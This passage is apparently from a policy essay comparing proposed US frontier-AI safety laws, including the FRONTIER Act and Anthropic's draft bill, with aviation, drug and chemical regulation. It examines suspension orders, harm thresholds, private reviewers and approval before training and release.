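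An airworthiness directive normally stays in force until the airline fixes the fault, whereas orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 616 days. Under the Act's time limits, it would have needed a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. If an official missed one of those deadlines, the developer could resume use of the model without having fixed it.

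Anthropic's draft is closer to the 1976 version of TSCA, under which the EPA had to seek an injunction if a company objected to a proposed order. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model. According to Stanciuc, a model could be blocked only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

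The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Involving a court would have a constitutional advantage if *Freedman v. Maryland* applied to AI, but a drafter could keep that advantage without requiring the danger to be imminent.

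Amodei drew a comparison with the FAA, which can refuse to certify a design without proving that it will crash. He wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards. Under the October draft, by contrast, a model could fall well short of those standards and stay on sale because nobody could prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

The numerical thresholds also fit single disasters better than harm spread across many events. The FRONTIER Act counts deaths or damage "arising from a single incident". Either 737 MAX crash would have passed the 50-death threshold. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people, but they died separately in many towns, so a lawyer could argue that no single incident had killed more than a few. Likewise, criminals who used a model in 10,000 thefts of $200,000 each would take $2 billion, but no single theft would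 come near the $1 billion threshold.

### Outside reviewers and what follows from their findings

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to review a developer's safety practices. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to hire one if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The reviewer would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

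These reviews would follow the calendar more than the release of new models. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a developer could release two versions between reviews. The first reviews could also be delayed, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have up to a year after the first licence to hire a reviewer. If both steps took the full time allowed, Anthropic could release about seven versions before then.

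Reviewers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA uses a similar test, but for specific patients with a specific disease. Someone reviewing an AI model would have to add up its benefits to programmers, doctors and everyone else, then compare them with the small chance of a disaster. Competent reviewers could easily disagree, and the bill leaves most of the method to them and to later regulations.

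Bullock found that under the Great American AI Act draft, a developer could face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but it was unclear whether the developer had to fix anything the auditor found. The FRONTIER Act goes further. A developer would have 14 days to tell the reviewer what it had done or planned to do about each recommendation, and the reviewer would have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The bill doesn't directly order the developer to follow the recommendations, but it directs officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until they did, the government's main remedy for a serious fault would be an emergency order, issued at the Secretary's discretion.

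All schemes that use private reviewers risk repeating the Industrial Bio-Test scandal, in which companies hired a laboratory that invented results. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects competition to favour whichever auditor causes the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards, because the government would check a reviewer's independence before licensing it and could revoke the licence if the reviewer's methods became obsolete. But the bill would also protect reviewers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Insurers might refuse to cover reviewers without this protection, but it would make losing the licence the main penalty for carelessness.

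Anthropic's draft has the weakest controls of the three. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications, and Hashim notes that the department could never set standards for them. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Industrial Bio-Test could have met that condition, since its customers wanted favourable results even without a contract that tied payment to them.

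Federal oversight would also need money. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but none of the bill's nine sections provides a comparable sum. The fees it would charge developers are only for running their register.

### Models that the thresholds miss

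The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt ordinary models if they started to exceed 10^26 operations, but only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained as efficiently as DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's framework uses the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations and suggests that a capability threshold may be needed later.

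The FRONTIER Act has a less obvious gap for companies that have not started selling anything. A company counts as a "large" developer only if it both has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory could raise $5 billion, train a powerful model and use it only for its own research. Because it had no revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework or report on the risks of internal use. It would not have to publish a report on the model either, because it had not released it. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could suspend the model, but officials might not know that the model existed. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company, because it applies to any developer above the computing threshold that meets either its revenue test or its spending test.

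The FRONTIER Act handles changes to a model better than California's law does. It gives examples of a "substantial modification", including new features and the release of weights, and requires officials to publish criteria within 180 days. But the definition is partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer must also describe its own process for deciding which changes count. Boeing was similarly the first to decide how to describe its flight-control software on the 737 MAX, so the official criteria would need to leave little room for argument.

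Anthropic's framework would require a new system card for a model that is "materially more capable" than any the developer has already deployed, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A developer could avoid the first condition by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them material compared with the previous model. The framework's six-monthly risk reports would probably reveal the accumulated change, though perhaps months after customers began using the improved model.

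### Approval before training and release

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* is the fullest adaptation of aircraft certification to AI. Its proposed process applies only to the largest projects and has five phases, running from the developer's plans before training to monitoring after release. The developer needs one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Between the two, it must show through experiments that the model meets each requirement in the certification basis.

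The burden of proof is therefore on the developer throughout, and a model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. The closest equivalent in aviation to the training approval is the experimental certificate that a prototype needs before its first flight, though a company can design and build the prototype freely. Salvador requires approval earlier because a model can be stolen or used inside the company before its release.

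Salvador identifies five main difficulties:

- A developer might deploy a model without approval.
- The regulator has to specify what a model must achieve before deployment.
- Experiments on models may be unreliable.
- The process needs a way to screen out safe models early.
- The burden of regulation has to stay low.

The second and third are the most serious for now, because no test can yet prove a powerful model harmless. The fifth could become just as serious. If every release needed both approvals and each added 30 days, a 75-day cycle would grow to 135 days, making releases 44% less frequent. The regulator could reduce the delay by reviewing the next training plan while the developer was still testing the previous model.

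The Future of Life Institute's AI Threat Prevention Act, written by Hamza Chaudhry, would require independent safety testing before anyone, including the developer, uses or deploys a covered system. It is stricter than drug law about who does the testing, since drug companies can run their own trials. The most important detail is what test result would block a release, because if the Act required only testing, a developer could still release a model that had done badly. The proposal would also ban the most dangerous systems outright.

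An older bill in Congress, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government test models. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, but the department would need enough specialists to test every model on time.

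Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a Cabinet-level department to enforce it (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The nearest precedent is the section of TSCA that banned PCBs by name. Chemists could identify a PCB from its structure, but inspectors would need a capability test to identify a superintelligent model, and developers would need one that worked before training finished. A ban would therefore depend on the same unsettled testing methods as an approval system.

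### Developers who propose their own rules

Anthropic stands to gain from some parts of its draft. The draft would make the Commerce Department go to court before repeating a suspension like June's of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so the company could follow one set of rules. Hashim adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. A company can reasonably want protection from arbitrary orders, but this draft would also protect it from well-founded ones.

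The draft is weaker than Anthropic's framework in several ways. In June the company warned of "evaluator shopping", developers seeking out the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal system that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. A company spokesperson nevertheless told Politico that the draft represented the framework's proposals. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law.

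The draft is not worse than the FRONTIER Act in every respect. Hashim says it has good rules on company security and also covers automated AI research and models that escape containment. Those rules would cost Anthropic money, which counts against the idea that the company wrote the whole draft for its own benefit.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has a different weakness. Khan finds that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. A company can support such requirements with little immediate burden, because they can't bind it until someone works out how to apply them. A drafter could fix this by setting deadlines for developing the methods, and interim rules that apply if the deadlines are missed.

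A developer's support is not a good reason to reject a proposal. Aviation industry leaders asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s, and those rules became the basis of the system that Amodei now wants to copy. These leaders also accepted that the government could refuse to certify their aircraft. Anthropic's framework lists similar powers among its options, including a ban on deploying further models until a developer corrects its violations. The company could show that it is serious about the comparison with the FAA by including the power to impose such a ban in its revised bill.
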